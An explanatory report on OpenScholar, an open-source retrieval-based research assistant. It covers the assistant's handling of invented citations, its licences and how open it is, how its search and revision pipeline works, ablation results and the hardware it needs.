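# OpenScholar as an open-source alternative to commercial AI research assistants

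## What OpenScholar is and which commercial tools it is set against

OpenScholar is an AI research assistant that searches 45 million open-access papers to answer scientific questions and cites the papers it uses. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, put it online in November 2024 with its code, model and data, and published the work in *Nature* on 4 February 2026. The best-known research assistants are commercial. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity all include one, and smaller companies such as Elicit and Consensus sell assistants for academic papers. These companies keep the model, the search index or both private. Scientists and university libraries have to decide whether OpenScholar, which is free, can do the same job.

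### Why a model working from memory invents references

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. Training produces a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, but the model keeps no copy of the documents it learned from. Without a search tool, it has to use those numbers to put together a reference from a surname that often appears near the topic, a journal that publishes on it, and a likely year. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that spelling errors become rarer as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but that models can only guess at many facts, such as a pet's birthday, that follow no pattern. OpenAI also blames benchmarks that count only right answers, since a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. On one set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini left 1% unanswered and got 75% wrong.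 The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got almost the same share right, but left 52% unanswered and got 26% wrong.

Language models should recall some references better than others, because a famous paper appears in thousands of bibliographies and an obscure one in only a handful. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for 100 references on twenty computer science topics and checked each by hand. Nineteen did not exist. Among the rest, the match with the true record rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75), and above roughly 1,000 citations the model reproduced the record almost word for word. The 19% is not a general rate, because the study tested one model in one field and the prompt left no room for an explanation or a refusal. The model was least reliable on little-cited papers, which are the ones a researcher is least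 likely to know already.

Invented references are hard to spot. One of Niimi's examples combines the surnames of real marketing scholars, a real journal and a phrase from a real title into a reference to an article that doesn't exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points to conference papers in which several expert reviewers missed such references.

Newer models invent fewer references, but still too many to be trusted unaided. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. Across all models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that appeared in none of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate,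 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were false. Fifty of the 69 passages had been published with an invented reference, so they may be harder than ordinary ones.

They found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were not reliably worse than proprietary ones, but that small models were worse than large ones from the same developer. Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters gave a verifiable reference in 0.9% of responses. OpenScholar's model is the same size, so its performance depends almost entirely on the text the system gives it.

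### What retrieval changes

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching relevant text first and having the model write its answer from that text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They separated two kinds of memory. One is the model's weights, which nobody can read or easily correct. The other is a store of text with an index for searching it, in their case Wikipedia in 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turns the question and every passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar, and picks the closest passages. Writing x for the question, z for a passage and y for the answer, one version of their system computes

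p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over the few best passages. A passage counts for more the better it matches the question. OpenScholar uses a simpler arrangement and hands the model its best passages all together, along with the question.

Replacing the text store updates the information available to the system without retraining. Readers can open the passage a sentence is based on. Each citation points to a record in the store, so the cited paper exists.

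Even with retrieval, a model can still draw on its own memory. Lewis and colleagues found that, on one test, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This ability helps in a quiz but is a risk when the model writes citations. *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024), the OpenScholar launch post on Ai2's site, concedes that the system may still produce a citation from memory, possibly to a paper that does not exist. In the demo, such citations appear without a link. A model can also garble a record it has just retrieved, which is why *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) argues that connecting a model to a database does not by itself solve the problem.

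### Who built OpenScholar, and its two versions

OpenScholar grew out of lead author Akari Asai's doctoral work on retrieval-augmented models at the University of Washington. Asai told AIhub that the dissertation argued that larger models alone would not fix invented facts and outdated knowledge. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, the senior author, holds posts at both the university and Ai2. The team first tried a model with Google's search data. According to a University of Washington press release, the model cited marginally relevant papers, relied on a single paper or drew on a random blog post, so the researchers built a collection of scientific papers instead.

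The preprint, Asai, He and colleagues' *OpenScholar* (2024), lists co-authors from Meta, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the universities of Illinois and North Carolina. One of them, Wen-tau Yih of Meta, also worked on the 2020 RAG paper. Ai2 opened a public demo on 19 November 2024 and called the system a research prototype. Queries came in faster than the team had expected, many from working scientists. Other systems already used retrieval, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026). OpenScholar added a large store of papers and a step in which the model criticises and revises its own draft.

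OpenScholar's journal paper appeared fourteen months after the preprint, and the commercial products changed in that time. Price (2026), in *Journal Article*, a notice on a library news site, quotes *Nature*'s news story, which reported that OpenAI and other firms had meanwhile used similar methods to add "deep research" tools to their chatbots. The systems OpenScholar beat in its paper are mostly those of 2024. Ai2 has also developed newer systems. Its *Now in Nature* (2026) describes how OpenScholar led to ScholarQA, then to the report writer in Asta, Ai2's current research platform, and to DR Tulu, a successor that searches in several steps. The launch post no longer uses the OpenScholar name. The text that LaLIST's *Ai2 OpenScholar* copied in November 2024 introduces "Ai2 OpenScholar", but the version now on Ai2's site uses "our system" instead.

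The name also covers more than one system. OS-8B uses the team's own 8-billion-parameter model, made by further training Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. OS-GPT4o uses the same paper store and search, but OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o writes the answers, so of the two, only OS-8B runs on an open model. The distinction is easy to miss because OS-GPT4o has the better headline result. Experts preferred its answers to human-written ones 70% of the time, compared with 51% for OS-8B. Asai's launch post gives the 70% figure for both versions together.

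### What a user can inspect in each kind of assistant

A careful user might want to examine four layers of a research assistant: the model that writes, the index it searches, the ranking that determines which papers reach the model, and the prompts, or standing instructions, that steer it. Research assistants are general chatbots, specialist commercial products or open systems, and these three kinds differ sharply on the four layers.

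| Assistant | Model | Search index | Ranking | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots with deep research (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Perplexity) | Usually named, not released | Closed | Closed | Closed, apart from some that Anthropic published |
| Specialist products (Elicit, Consensus) | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| OS-GPT4o | Closed (GPT-4o) | Paper store open, outside search services closed | Open for the final selection | Open |
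| OS-8B | Open weights | Paper store open, outside search services closed | Open for the final selection | Open |

Deep research is a mode in which a model searches, reads and searches again over many steps before it writes a report. Users can see a fair amount of this process in the chatbots. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can edit the plan before the run, choose which websites to search, and see a list of sources and a history of what the system did. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, describe an editable plan for Google's agent too, with running summaries of the model's reasoning. Anthropic has explained the design of Claude's Research mode, in which a lead agent sends several others to search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. ArthurChiao (2025), who translated Anthropic's article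 into Chinese, found the published prompts more practical than the article.

Even with a log of searches, a user cannot see why one paper ranked above another or which papers the index lacks. Outside researchers constantly run into this problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses neither loaded nor appeared in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, so they had probably never existed, though a real page that the archive missed would also be counted. The rate was 13.3% for Google's deep research agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent cites only pages it has visited, but they could not check this without access to its internals. These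 were 2025 systems and the rates have probably changed, but outside researchers still lack the access they need to explain them.

Perplexity Pro had no API, so Asai and colleagues used a script to collect its answers through a web browser. They could not score its citations because the screen did not show the passage behind each one.

Elicit and Consensus search scholarly literature rather than the whole web, which keeps stray blog posts out of their results. Users can open and judge the cited papers but cannot inspect how the search chose them.

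Open systems differ in how much they make public. PaperQA2, a literature-review agent that Asai and colleagues compared with OpenScholar, has public code, but it ran on GPT-4o and its developers did not release the collection of papers it searched. OpenScholar is much more open, but not fully. Besides searching its own paper store, both OS-8B and OS-GPT4o send queries to Semantic Scholar, Ai2's academic search engine, and to the commercial search company You.com, and users cannot inspect how either service ranks results.

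### Three things "open" can mean

In its loosest sense, "open" means free to use. ChatGPT is free to use, according to OpenAI's help pages, but its main models are closed. OpenScholar's demo is also free to use, but it may not match the downloadable version. Ai2's demo page mentions over 8 million papers, while the released data store has 45 million.

Open weights are a stronger commitment because anyone can download the model and run it for as long as they like. But without the training data and code, they cannot see what the model learned from or rebuild it. Llama 3.1 is open in this way.

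A full release adds the data and the code. In 2024, Asai described OpenScholar as the first such release of a complete pipeline for a scientific assistant, as far as the team knew. The release covers what the team built on top of Llama, but not the text Llama was trained on, which Meta has not published. Companies also release single parts. In *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, Google announced its closed Deep Research agent and an open-source test for research agents.

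The first difference is cost. The provider of a free service can change its terms, and OpenAI already sets deep research limits by subscription plan. With open weights, users pay for computing instead. Hajishirzi, one of OpenScholar's developers, has said that running it costs a fraction of what GPT-5 with deep research does, but that estimate leaves out the work of setting it up. Users of OS-GPT4o also pay OpenAI a fee for every question.

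The options differ more in reproducibility. ChatGPT's deep research ran on o3 and o4-mini until OpenAI moved it to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*, so the same question asked before and after the change went to different systems. OpenAI lets users choose an older model while it remains available. OS-GPT4o has the same weakness because nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of GPT-4o. Downloaded copies of OS-8B and its paper store stay the same, but OpenScholar also uses live results from Semantic Scholar and You.com, which change.

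OpenAI does not offer deep research in every country, but anyone with suitable hardware can download and run OpenScholar's model. Other teams can also build on its code. *Medea*, an AI agent for drug discovery from another group, includes a tool called OpenScholarReasoning that turns a screened set of papers into a report. OpenScholar's data store excludes paywalled papers for copyright reasons, and Asai concedes that this can significantly weaken its answers in fields that publish mostly behind paywalls.

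## Checking what was released and under which licences

OpenScholar's parts are in eleven public repositories. Four are on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and seven are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. No single licence covers them all, so a company that wants to build the system into a product, or a group that wants to pass on a modified copy, has to check the licence for each part. A university that only wants to run the system for its own staff has little to worry about.

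| Part | Where to find it | Licence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for running, searching and training | GitHub, AkariAsai/OpenScholar | Apache 2.0 | Any use, including commercial, if notices stay in place |
| OS-8B weights | Hugging Face, OpenSciLM/Llama-3.1_OpenScholar-8B | Meta's Llama 3.1 licence (the card first said Apache 2.0) | Use and redistribution on Meta's conditions |
| Retriever and reranker weights | Hugging Face, OpenScholar_Retriever and OpenScholar_Reranker | None named in the main README | Depends on each model's own page |
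| Datastore, text and index | Hugging Face, OpenScholar-DataStore-V2 and V3 | ODC-By for the source collection | Copying and adapting the collection with credit; each paper keeps its own terms |
| Training data | Hugging Face, OS_Train_Data | None named in the main README | Depends on the dataset's own page |
| ScholarQABench | GitHub, AkariAsai/ScholarQABench | MIT for code, ODC-By for data | Any use with credit; three older datasets keep their own terms |
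| Expert evaluation interface and results | GitHub, AkariAsai/OpenScholar_ExpertEval | None named in the main README | Depends on the repository's own page |
| Demo code | GitHub, allenai/openscilm | None named in its README | Reading; reuse needs a licence or permission |
| 50,000 demo queries | Hugging Face, Literature Synthesis Queries | CC BY 4.0 | Any use with credit |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard open-source software licences that let companies use the code in closed products. Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights. CC BY is a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit, and ODC-By is a similar licence for databases. Asai and colleagues link to the retriever, reranker, training data and expert evaluation from the README, the main code's introductory file, but give no licences for them there. Users should look for a licence before reusing these parts, because posting a file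 publicly does not by itself give others the right to adapt or redistribute it. They should also check the terms of Contriever and the BGE reranker, the older models from which the retriever and reranker were developed.

The released files broadly match the preprint, but some numbers differ. Asai and colleagues give the reranker 340 million parameters, while the project's Hugging Face page, *OpenSciLM*, lists 0.6 billion. The preprint reports 130,000 training examples for OS-8B, but the README lists 13,000. One of the training figures may be a typo, or the smaller one may exclude the general-purpose examples that the team mixed in.

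The datastore has two versions, V2 with papers up to January 2023 and V3 with papers up to October 2024. The figure of 45 million papers refers to V3, but the team ran its published tests on V2 because it had built the benchmark and the models before V3 existed. Anyone who wants to skip the search step can download the team's saved search results from a Google Drive folder.

The benchmark's terms appear in *ScholarQABench* (2024), a copy of its README in the software directory Ecosyste.ms. Of the 2,967 new questions, 108 have expert-written answers and 100 have lists of points a good answer should contain. The other 2,759, on biomedicine and neuroscience, have neither, so they can be used to test an assistant's citations but not whether its answers are correct.

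Ai2's *Literature Synthesis Queries* contains questions that people typed into the public demo, each with a subject and a purpose such as finding papers. Ai2 says it intends the dataset for research and education, in line with its Responsible Use Guidelines. The CC BY licence allows commercial use, so this statement is probably a request rather than a legal limit, but a cautious company would check with Ai2.

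### The wrong licence on the 8B model

The original text of Ai2's *Model Card for Llama-3.1_OpenScholar-8B* lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0 and, in the same paragraph, describes the model as a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The two statements conflict because Llama is not under Apache 2.0 but under what Meta (2024) calls "a custom commercial license".

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* allows people to use, change and redistribute the model for free, with conditions. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence and a fixed copyright notice, and display the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who distributes a model built from Llama or trained on its output must give it a name that begins with "Llama". Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which rules out certain purposes. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out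 need separate permission. Apache 2.0 has its own rules about notices but doesn't restrict users by purpose or size.

In *License incompatibility*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, the user qiuqiu666 told the developers that they had left out the Llama licence, the notice, the "Built with Llama" label and any mention of the acceptable use policy. The user also suggested dropping the Apache tag. A further complaint, about the model's name, was mistaken because the name already began with "Llama". An older link in the README uses the name OpenScholar_Llama-3.1-8B, so the team had probably renamed the model to follow Meta's rule.

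Asai apologised for the late reply and wrote, "I've updated the license now." Asai explained that the Apache label had been selected by mistake when uploading the model, and added that the team did acknowledge Meta's licence and had put Llama 3.1 in the name for that reason. Asai did not address the missing notice or the "Built with Llama" label. Hugging Face lists the model's last update as 19 July 2025, which is probably when Asai corrected the licence. If so, the wrong label was up for eight months.

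OS-8B's Apache 2.0 label misled at least one person. In *Why did you mix proprietary Llama with Free Software?*, a discussion of another project, users objected that its developers had put an MIT licence on software that relied on a Llama model. One of them proposed OS-8B as a replacement because it seemed to be "a true Apache 2.0 finetune", but Meta's terms would have applied to that model too.

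The model card for OS-8B once said Apache 2.0, but that did not cancel Meta's conditions. The OpenScholar team could release its own work on the model under Apache 2.0 but not Meta's, and nobody can separate the two within one set of weights. Anyone who downloaded OS-8B under the old label should therefore treat it as a Llama model, and should be wary of old copies of the card, which are still online. Meta's conditions require little of most users. A library that runs OS-8B internally has to follow the use policy, and a group that shares a modified version has to add a few files and choose the right name. The use policy is the bigger difference from Apache 2.0, because people who choose Apache software expect to be able to use it for anything.

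The reranker may have a similar problem, because the team trained it on passages that Llama 3 70B Instruct had graded for relevance. That is an older Meta model with a separate licence, so anyone planning to redistribute the reranker should also read Meta's terms on model output.

### What the papers' own licences allow

"Open access" has two senses. In the strict sense, readers may copy, share and reuse a paper, usually under CC BY. In the loose sense, the paper is free to read, but ordinary copyright or a narrower licence governs any other use. Some Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use, and some forbid sharing altered versions.

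The difference matters here because the OpenScholar team redistributed the papers' text, cutting it into 250-word passages and putting them online for others to download. The text comes from peS2o, a collection that Ai2 prepared for training language models. *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC)* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023) describes a collection of about 40 million open-access papers, released under ODC-By. Its parent collection has the same licence, according to Ai2's *S2ORC*.

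Under ODC-By, Ai2 lets anyone who credits peS2o copy and adapt the database as a whole, but an author or publisher may still hold copyright in any given paper. Users cannot easily filter for the most permissively licensed papers, because a peS2o record holds the text, two dates, a source, a version and an identifier, but no licence. They would have to look up each paper's terms elsewhere. These remaining rights hardly affect a researcher who reads a few quoted sentences and follows the link, but a company that republishes long passages or sells access to the datastore takes on more risk.

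In version 2 of peS2o, about 8.3 million documents have full text and 30.7 million have only a title and abstract. The "over 8 million papers" on Ai2's demo page may be the full texts. Soldaini and Lo list filters for the abstracts' language, length, publication date and scanning errors, but none for open-access status. Asai wrote that the datastore includes only open-access papers. This is probably true of the full texts, but many of the abstracts may belong to paywalled articles.

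OpenScholar treats papers it finds on the web similarly, adding the full text to its candidates if a paper is open access and only the abstract if it isn't.

Leaving out paywalled text also made the release possible, because a datastore of subscription articles would have been very hard to share. PaperQA2's private collection could include licence-protected papers that Asai and colleagues could not get. Asai suggests that future systems could use paywalled papers responsibly by limiting word-for-word copying and sending readers to the publisher's site. That might improve the answers, but developers would still need to store text they could not share, so users would be able to inspect less than they can now.

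### How it measures up to the definition of open source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves licences for open-source software, published a definition of open source AI in October 2024, three weeks before OpenScholar's launch. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They do not have to publish all of the data, since some may be private or under copyright.

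The OpenScholar team's own additions come close to passing. The code has an OSI-approved licence and includes the training scripts. The training examples are available to download, and the preprint explains how the team used Llama 3.1 70B to write and filter the synthetic ones. The main gap is that some parts lack licence information.

Llama 3.1 meets none of the three requirements. According to the European Open Source AI Index, its weights come under a custom licence that the OSI does not recognise, and Meta's repository has code only for running the model. Meta has not published the training text. It gives the text's size, more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but does not list the sources, so outsiders could not use this description to build an equivalent model. Meta's use policy also breaks the rule that people may use the system for any purpose.

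OS-8B's weights are Llama's weights after some further training, so it fails the OSI's definition of open source AI for all the same reasons. It is an open-weight model whose last stage of training anyone can inspect. OS-GPT4o also fails the definition, for the simpler reason that OpenAI has never released GPT-4o.

Some people think the OSI's rule is too lenient and that developers should have to release the data itself, a view reflected in the title of an OSI forum discussion, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. One participant wrote that everyone could agree that Llama falls short of the OSI's definition, while Ai2's OLMo, a language model released with its training data, probably meets it. OpenScholar's fine-tuning data would satisfy both the OSI's rule and the stricter one, but Llama's pretraining data satisfies neither.

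A more open version seems possible, because OpenScholar's search and feedback steps work with other language models and a developer could replace Llama with OLMo. The published scores would no longer apply, so someone would have to test the new combination. Fine-tuning OLMo on the released examples could also make Meta's naming rule apply again, because a Llama model wrote many of them.

Asai's claim to the first complete open pipeline, "from data to training recipes to model checkpoints", is fair for the assistant's paper store, search models, fine-tuning and benchmark. It is too broad if "complete" includes the underlying language model, Llama. The preprint's phrase "fully open-source checkpoints" is also too broad, because the OSI does not count Llama as open source. Ai2's February 2026 description of the checkpoints, index and data as "publicly available and free to use" is easier to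 defend.

Llama's training text is not available, which matters more to some users than to others. A librarian can use the released datastore to find out which papers the assistant can search. But a researcher who wants to know why OS-8B cited a paper from memory would need the training text, because most of what the model remembers came from it.

### The parts that were never open

Asai and colleagues write that OS-8B does not rely on proprietary language models or retrieval systems. This is true of the model that writes the answers, but the system they tested also called outside search services, and an OpenAI model graded some of the results.

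| Closed part | Who runs it | What it does | Can OS-8B run without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Writes the answers in OS-GPT4o | Yes |
| You.com search | You.com | Finds papers on the web | Yes, the README treats it as optional |
| Semantic Scholar search | Ai2 | Finds papers by keyword | Yes, in the simpler modes |
| GPT-4 grader | OpenAI | Scores computer science answers in ScholarQABench | Yes, but those scores need it |
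| Moderation service | OpenAI | Screens questions in the demo | Yes, outside the demo |

Asai and colleagues ask everyone who installs the code to set a Semantic Scholar access key, but only those who want web search need a You.com key. The simplest commands in the README call neither service, and the model answers from passages the user has already retrieved. Users can therefore run OpenScholar entirely locally, but this setup differs slightly from the system that produced the published scores.

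Semantic Scholar is less closed than You.com. Ai2 gives away much of the data behind it, including S2ORC, which it rebuilds continuously and offers for bulk download. But the search service runs on Ai2's servers, and Ai2 can change it at any time.

The demo relies on hosted services too. Its code, in Ai2's *openscilm* repository, requires keys for Semantic Scholar and for OpenAI's moderation service, plus credentials for the cloud company Modal if the user runs the models there. The repository's README is still largely Ai2's template for web applications, so it would be little help to a team that wanted its own copy of the demo.

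The demo also used a different search engine from the downloadable one. In December 2024 the README described the demo's engine as a "sparse-dense" retriever, which matches exact words as well as meanings, and included plans to offer it through Semantic Scholar. The downloadable retriever matches only meanings. Ai2 later made its index of passages available through Semantic Scholar, which lets outsiders query the index but doesn't give them a copy of the software.

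Ai2's newer hosted tools come with a contract instead of an open licence. Developers must accept a separate agreement (Ai2, 2025) to use the Asta corpus tools, which let AI agents search Ai2's database of papers.

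## Running a question through the system

OpenScholar answers a typical question in about a minute. In tests by Asai and colleagues, OS-8B took 0.9 minutes on average and OS-GPT4o took 1.5, while human experts spent 57 minutes on each answer. OpenScholar spends most of the minute searching for passages, ranking them, drafting an answer and revising it, none of which the user sees.

One question from those tests was a request for papers on synthetic data generation, "especially those that generate hard reasoning problems". Synthetic data is training material that a language model writes. OS-8B returned a numbered list of papers with a short description of each. One entry was MathGenie, a method for producing maths problems. An expert judge preferred the list to another expert's answer, which the judge thought covered too few papers.

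The preprint sums up the basic process in one line:

y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

Here x is the question and D is the datastore, which consists of the processed papers and their search index. The retrieval step, R, takes both and returns a short list of passages. The generator, G, is a language model that reads the question and those passages, then produces the answer, y, and a set of citations, C, each of which should point to one of the passages. If R returns nothing about MathGenie, G has no passage to cite for it. The formula describes ordinary retrieval-augmented generation and leaves out OpenScholar's main addition, a loop in which the model criticises its draft and can search again.

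### Cutting 45 million papers into passages

The developers prepared the datastore in advance by splitting the main text of each paper into 250-word blocks and putting the paper's title in front of each block. The splits don't follow sentence or section boundaries, so a block can start in the middle of an argument, and the title may be the only clue to its topic.

This produced about 234 million passages, or roughly five per paper, but the average is misleading. Only about a fifth of the papers in the previous version of peS2o, the collection behind the datastore, had full text. The rest were abstracts, which usually fit into one passage. If the version with 45 million papers has a similar mix, full-text papers supply around 85% of the passages, at about 20 each. The answer to a question about a detail of a method or result therefore depends heavily on whether the datastore includes the full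 text of the right paper.

The team then used the retriever to compute an embedding for every passage. The retriever's model card, University of Washington and Ai2's *OpenScholar Retriever*, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which the project's main README omits.

### Searching in three places

For each question, the retriever picks the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding. It can only find papers in the datastore.

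OpenScholar therefore also searches Semantic Scholar. Semantic Scholar handles long questions poorly, so the language model first generates keywords from the question. For the example, these might be "synthetic data generation" and "mathematical reasoning". OpenScholar takes the ten most-cited papers for each keyword and adds their abstracts to the text it has already collected.

For the web search, OpenScholar sends You.com the question as the user typed it and gets back ten results, all from academic sites such as arXiv and PubMed. Both outside searches can find papers published after the developers built the datastore. At this point OpenScholar has between a hundred and a thousand candidate passages.

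### Choosing the ten passages that count

Many of these candidates are of little use. The retriever computed each passage's embedding before the question was asked, so a passage that mentions synthetic data only in passing can still end up close to the question. The reranker corrects for this by processing the question and each passage together to score the passage's relevance. It has to compute new scores for every question, so it runs only on the few hundred candidates, because scoring all 234 million passages would take far too long.

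OpenScholar then keeps at most three passages from any one paper and adds the paper's citation count, scaled to a common range, to each passage's relevance score. The language model receives the ten best passages, or five if the question concerns a single paper.

Ten passages from the datastore come to about 2,500 words. Since each paper can supply at most three, they come from at least four papers. The first draft is therefore based on a few pages of text, however large the datastore is.

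Citation counts help filter out obscure work, but they put recent papers at a disadvantage because few researchers have had time to cite them. The Semantic Scholar search has the same bias, since it also puts the most-cited papers first.

Giving the model more passages might make ranking less important. Asai and colleagues tried this on the computer science questions in ScholarQABench. They measured citation F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of claims that are properly cited with the share of citations that support their claim. They also measured correctness, which is how well an answer covers the points experts listed, with some credit for general qualities such as length and citations.

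Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for OS-8B, can accept about 128,000 tokens, far more than ten passages require. Its correctness improved when the team raised the number of passages from five to ten, but fell when they added more, and its citation F1 dropped as low as 10. OS-8B remained strong up to 20 passages, with a citation F1 of around 40. A small model evidently needs training to use many passages, and even then it works better with a few well-chosen ones.

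### Drafting, criticising and revising

The model first writes a complete draft with citation markers tied to the passages. It then writes up to three notes on how to improve the draft, covering anything from organisation to missing content. Each note is an ordinary sentence, for example that the answer covers only one type of task and should include others.

If a note identifies a gap, the model also writes a new search query. OpenScholar runs the retrieval steps again and adds the new passages to the old ones. The model then works through the notes one at a time, revising the latest version of the answer each time. It does not write new notes after each revision because that would take longer and the team found that the original notes usually dealt with different problems.

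The last step is a citation check, in which the model looks for claims that need a source but lack one and inserts a citation if one of the passages supports the claim. Asai and colleagues describe no step that deletes a claim when the model finds no support for it. The same model writes and checks the text, so a misreading in the draft can easily survive. When adding a source to a finished sentence, the model may also cite a passage that is on the same topic but does not support the claim.

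Revision can also make an answer worse. While preparing training data, the team had Llama 3.1 70B compare first drafts with final versions, and it chose the first draft about 20% of the time. In those cases, the final version had been over-edited or had become repetitive. The answer about synthetic data also repeats itself, listing MathGenie as both item 3 and item 5. It also seems to cite four different passages from that paper, one more than the limit. The model may have written a note that the answer needed more papers, then added MathGenie as if it were new when a second search returned it again.

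### What each step contributes

Asai and colleagues measured the value of each step by rerunning the 100 computer science questions without it, a method known as ablation.

| Version | OS-8B correctness | OS-8B citation F1 | OS-GPT4o correctness | OS-GPT4o citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51.3 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Without reranker | 49.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Without feedback | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 31.0 |
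| Without citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 30.6 |
| With ordinary Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4 | 42.3 | – | – |

The reranker matters most. Removing it lowered citation F1 by about 20 points for OS-8B and about 17 for OS-GPT4o. Correctness fell much less, particularly for OS-8B, so an ablation that measured only answer quality would have missed most of the effect. With poorer passages, a model can apparently still write a reasonable answer, partly from what it learned in training, but it has little suitable evidence to cite.

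Without feedback, OS-GPT4o lost 8.5 points of citation F1 and 2.6 points of correctness. Removing feedback from OS-8B barely changed correctness and raised citation F1 by 2.3 points. Asai and colleagues conclude that more powerful models benefit more from criticising their own work. Another likely reason for the difference is that the team trained OS-8B on answers that had already been through the feedback loop, to improve its first drafts. A smaller model may also be worse at acting on its own criticism.

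These results come from only 100 questions in one field, and the preprint gives no margins of error. The models' output is also partly random, so two runs of the same system would score slightly differently. The 2.3-point gain from dropping feedback could well be chance, but the 20-point loss from dropping the reranker almost certainly isn't. On slow hardware, it is reasonable to try OS-8B without feedback first, but not without the reranker.

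### Three ways to run it

| Way of running it | What the user needs | What it searches | Who receives the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted demo | A web browser | Ai2's hosted index | Ai2 and its service providers |
| Released models with outside search | A good graphics card and access keys | Semantic Scholar and, optionally, You.com | The search services |
| Full self-hosting with OS-8B | The same card, plus a server for the index | The downloaded datastore | Nobody outside |

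The hosted demo is the easiest way to put a question to OpenScholar. At launch it answered only from open-access computer science papers, according to infoDOCKET's *Research Tools Prototype University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI* (2024), so early users who asked about medicine got a poor idea of what the full system could do. Ai2's announcement of the *Nature* paper linked to the demo in February 2026. The service may have changed or closed since, so anyone planning a class or library workshop around it should try it first. Users should not enter confidential research questions, because Ai2 has published 50,000 queries from the demo as a dataset.

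Users can run the released reranker and OS-8B on passages they fetch from an outside search service. They control the ranking and writing without having to store the index. The passages can come from whole papers as well as abstracts, because Semantic Scholar now offers Ai2's full-text index.

The drug-discovery agent *Medea* works similarly. A language model picks search terms from the user's request, and the agent searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, another catalogue of research, at the same time. It removes duplicates by title and by DOI, the standard identifier for a paper. Another step scores each paper for relevance and type of study before the OpenScholar tool writes the report. OpenScholar's writing stage can evidently work with another system's search, although the scores in the preprint don't measure how well.

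The models are now under OpenSciLM on Hugging Face, but the commands in the project's README use the older name, OpenScholar. Hugging Face normally redirects old names. If a script still can't find a model, using the new name may fix the problem.

Full self-hosting keeps every question on local hardware and doesn't depend on a company continuing to run a service. It also loses the two outside searches, so the system can't find papers published after the datastore's last update unless the user adds them.

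Ai2 has newer options for people who want a working tool and don't need OpenScholar itself. Its Scholar QA package can run in a Docker container or inside another Python program. According to Ai2, it draws on more than 11 million full texts and 100 million abstracts through the public search service, so users don't have to store an index. But it relies on closed language models, so it lacks the main advantage of OS-8B. Asta, Ai2's hosted platform, requires no installation, and Ai2's *Getting Started Guide* (2026) covers finding papers and generating reports with it.

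### The index needs far more memory than the models

OS-8B, the retriever and the reranker all fit on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, with room left for the passages and the answer. OS-8B has 8 billion parameters, which take about 16 GB at two bytes each. The retriever's weights are a 436 MB file on OpenScholar's Hugging Face page, and the reranker should need little more than 1 GB. OS-GPT4o needs less local memory because GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's computers.

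The index is much larger. Contriever, the model on which the retriever is based, produces 768 numbers for each passage. The number of values in the index is therefore

234 million × 768 ≈ 180 billion

and its size depends on how much space each value takes.

| Storage format | Approximate index size |
|---|---|
| Four bytes per number | 720 GB |
| Two bytes per number | 360 GB |
| One byte per number | 180 GB |
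| Heavy compression | 33 GB |

The preprint does not give the format, but the size of the downloaded index files will show which row applies. Two bytes per number is a common choice because it takes half the space of four and usually reduces accuracy very little.

Software that speeds up searching can add to these figures. GDELT Project's *Our Journey Towards User-Facing Vector Search* gives a formula for the space needed by Elasticsearch, a widely used search program. The formula adds the equivalent of 12 numbers to each passage. At four bytes per number, OpenScholar's index would need about 730 GB. Elasticsearch works well only if the whole index fits in memory, which rules out ordinary office machines.

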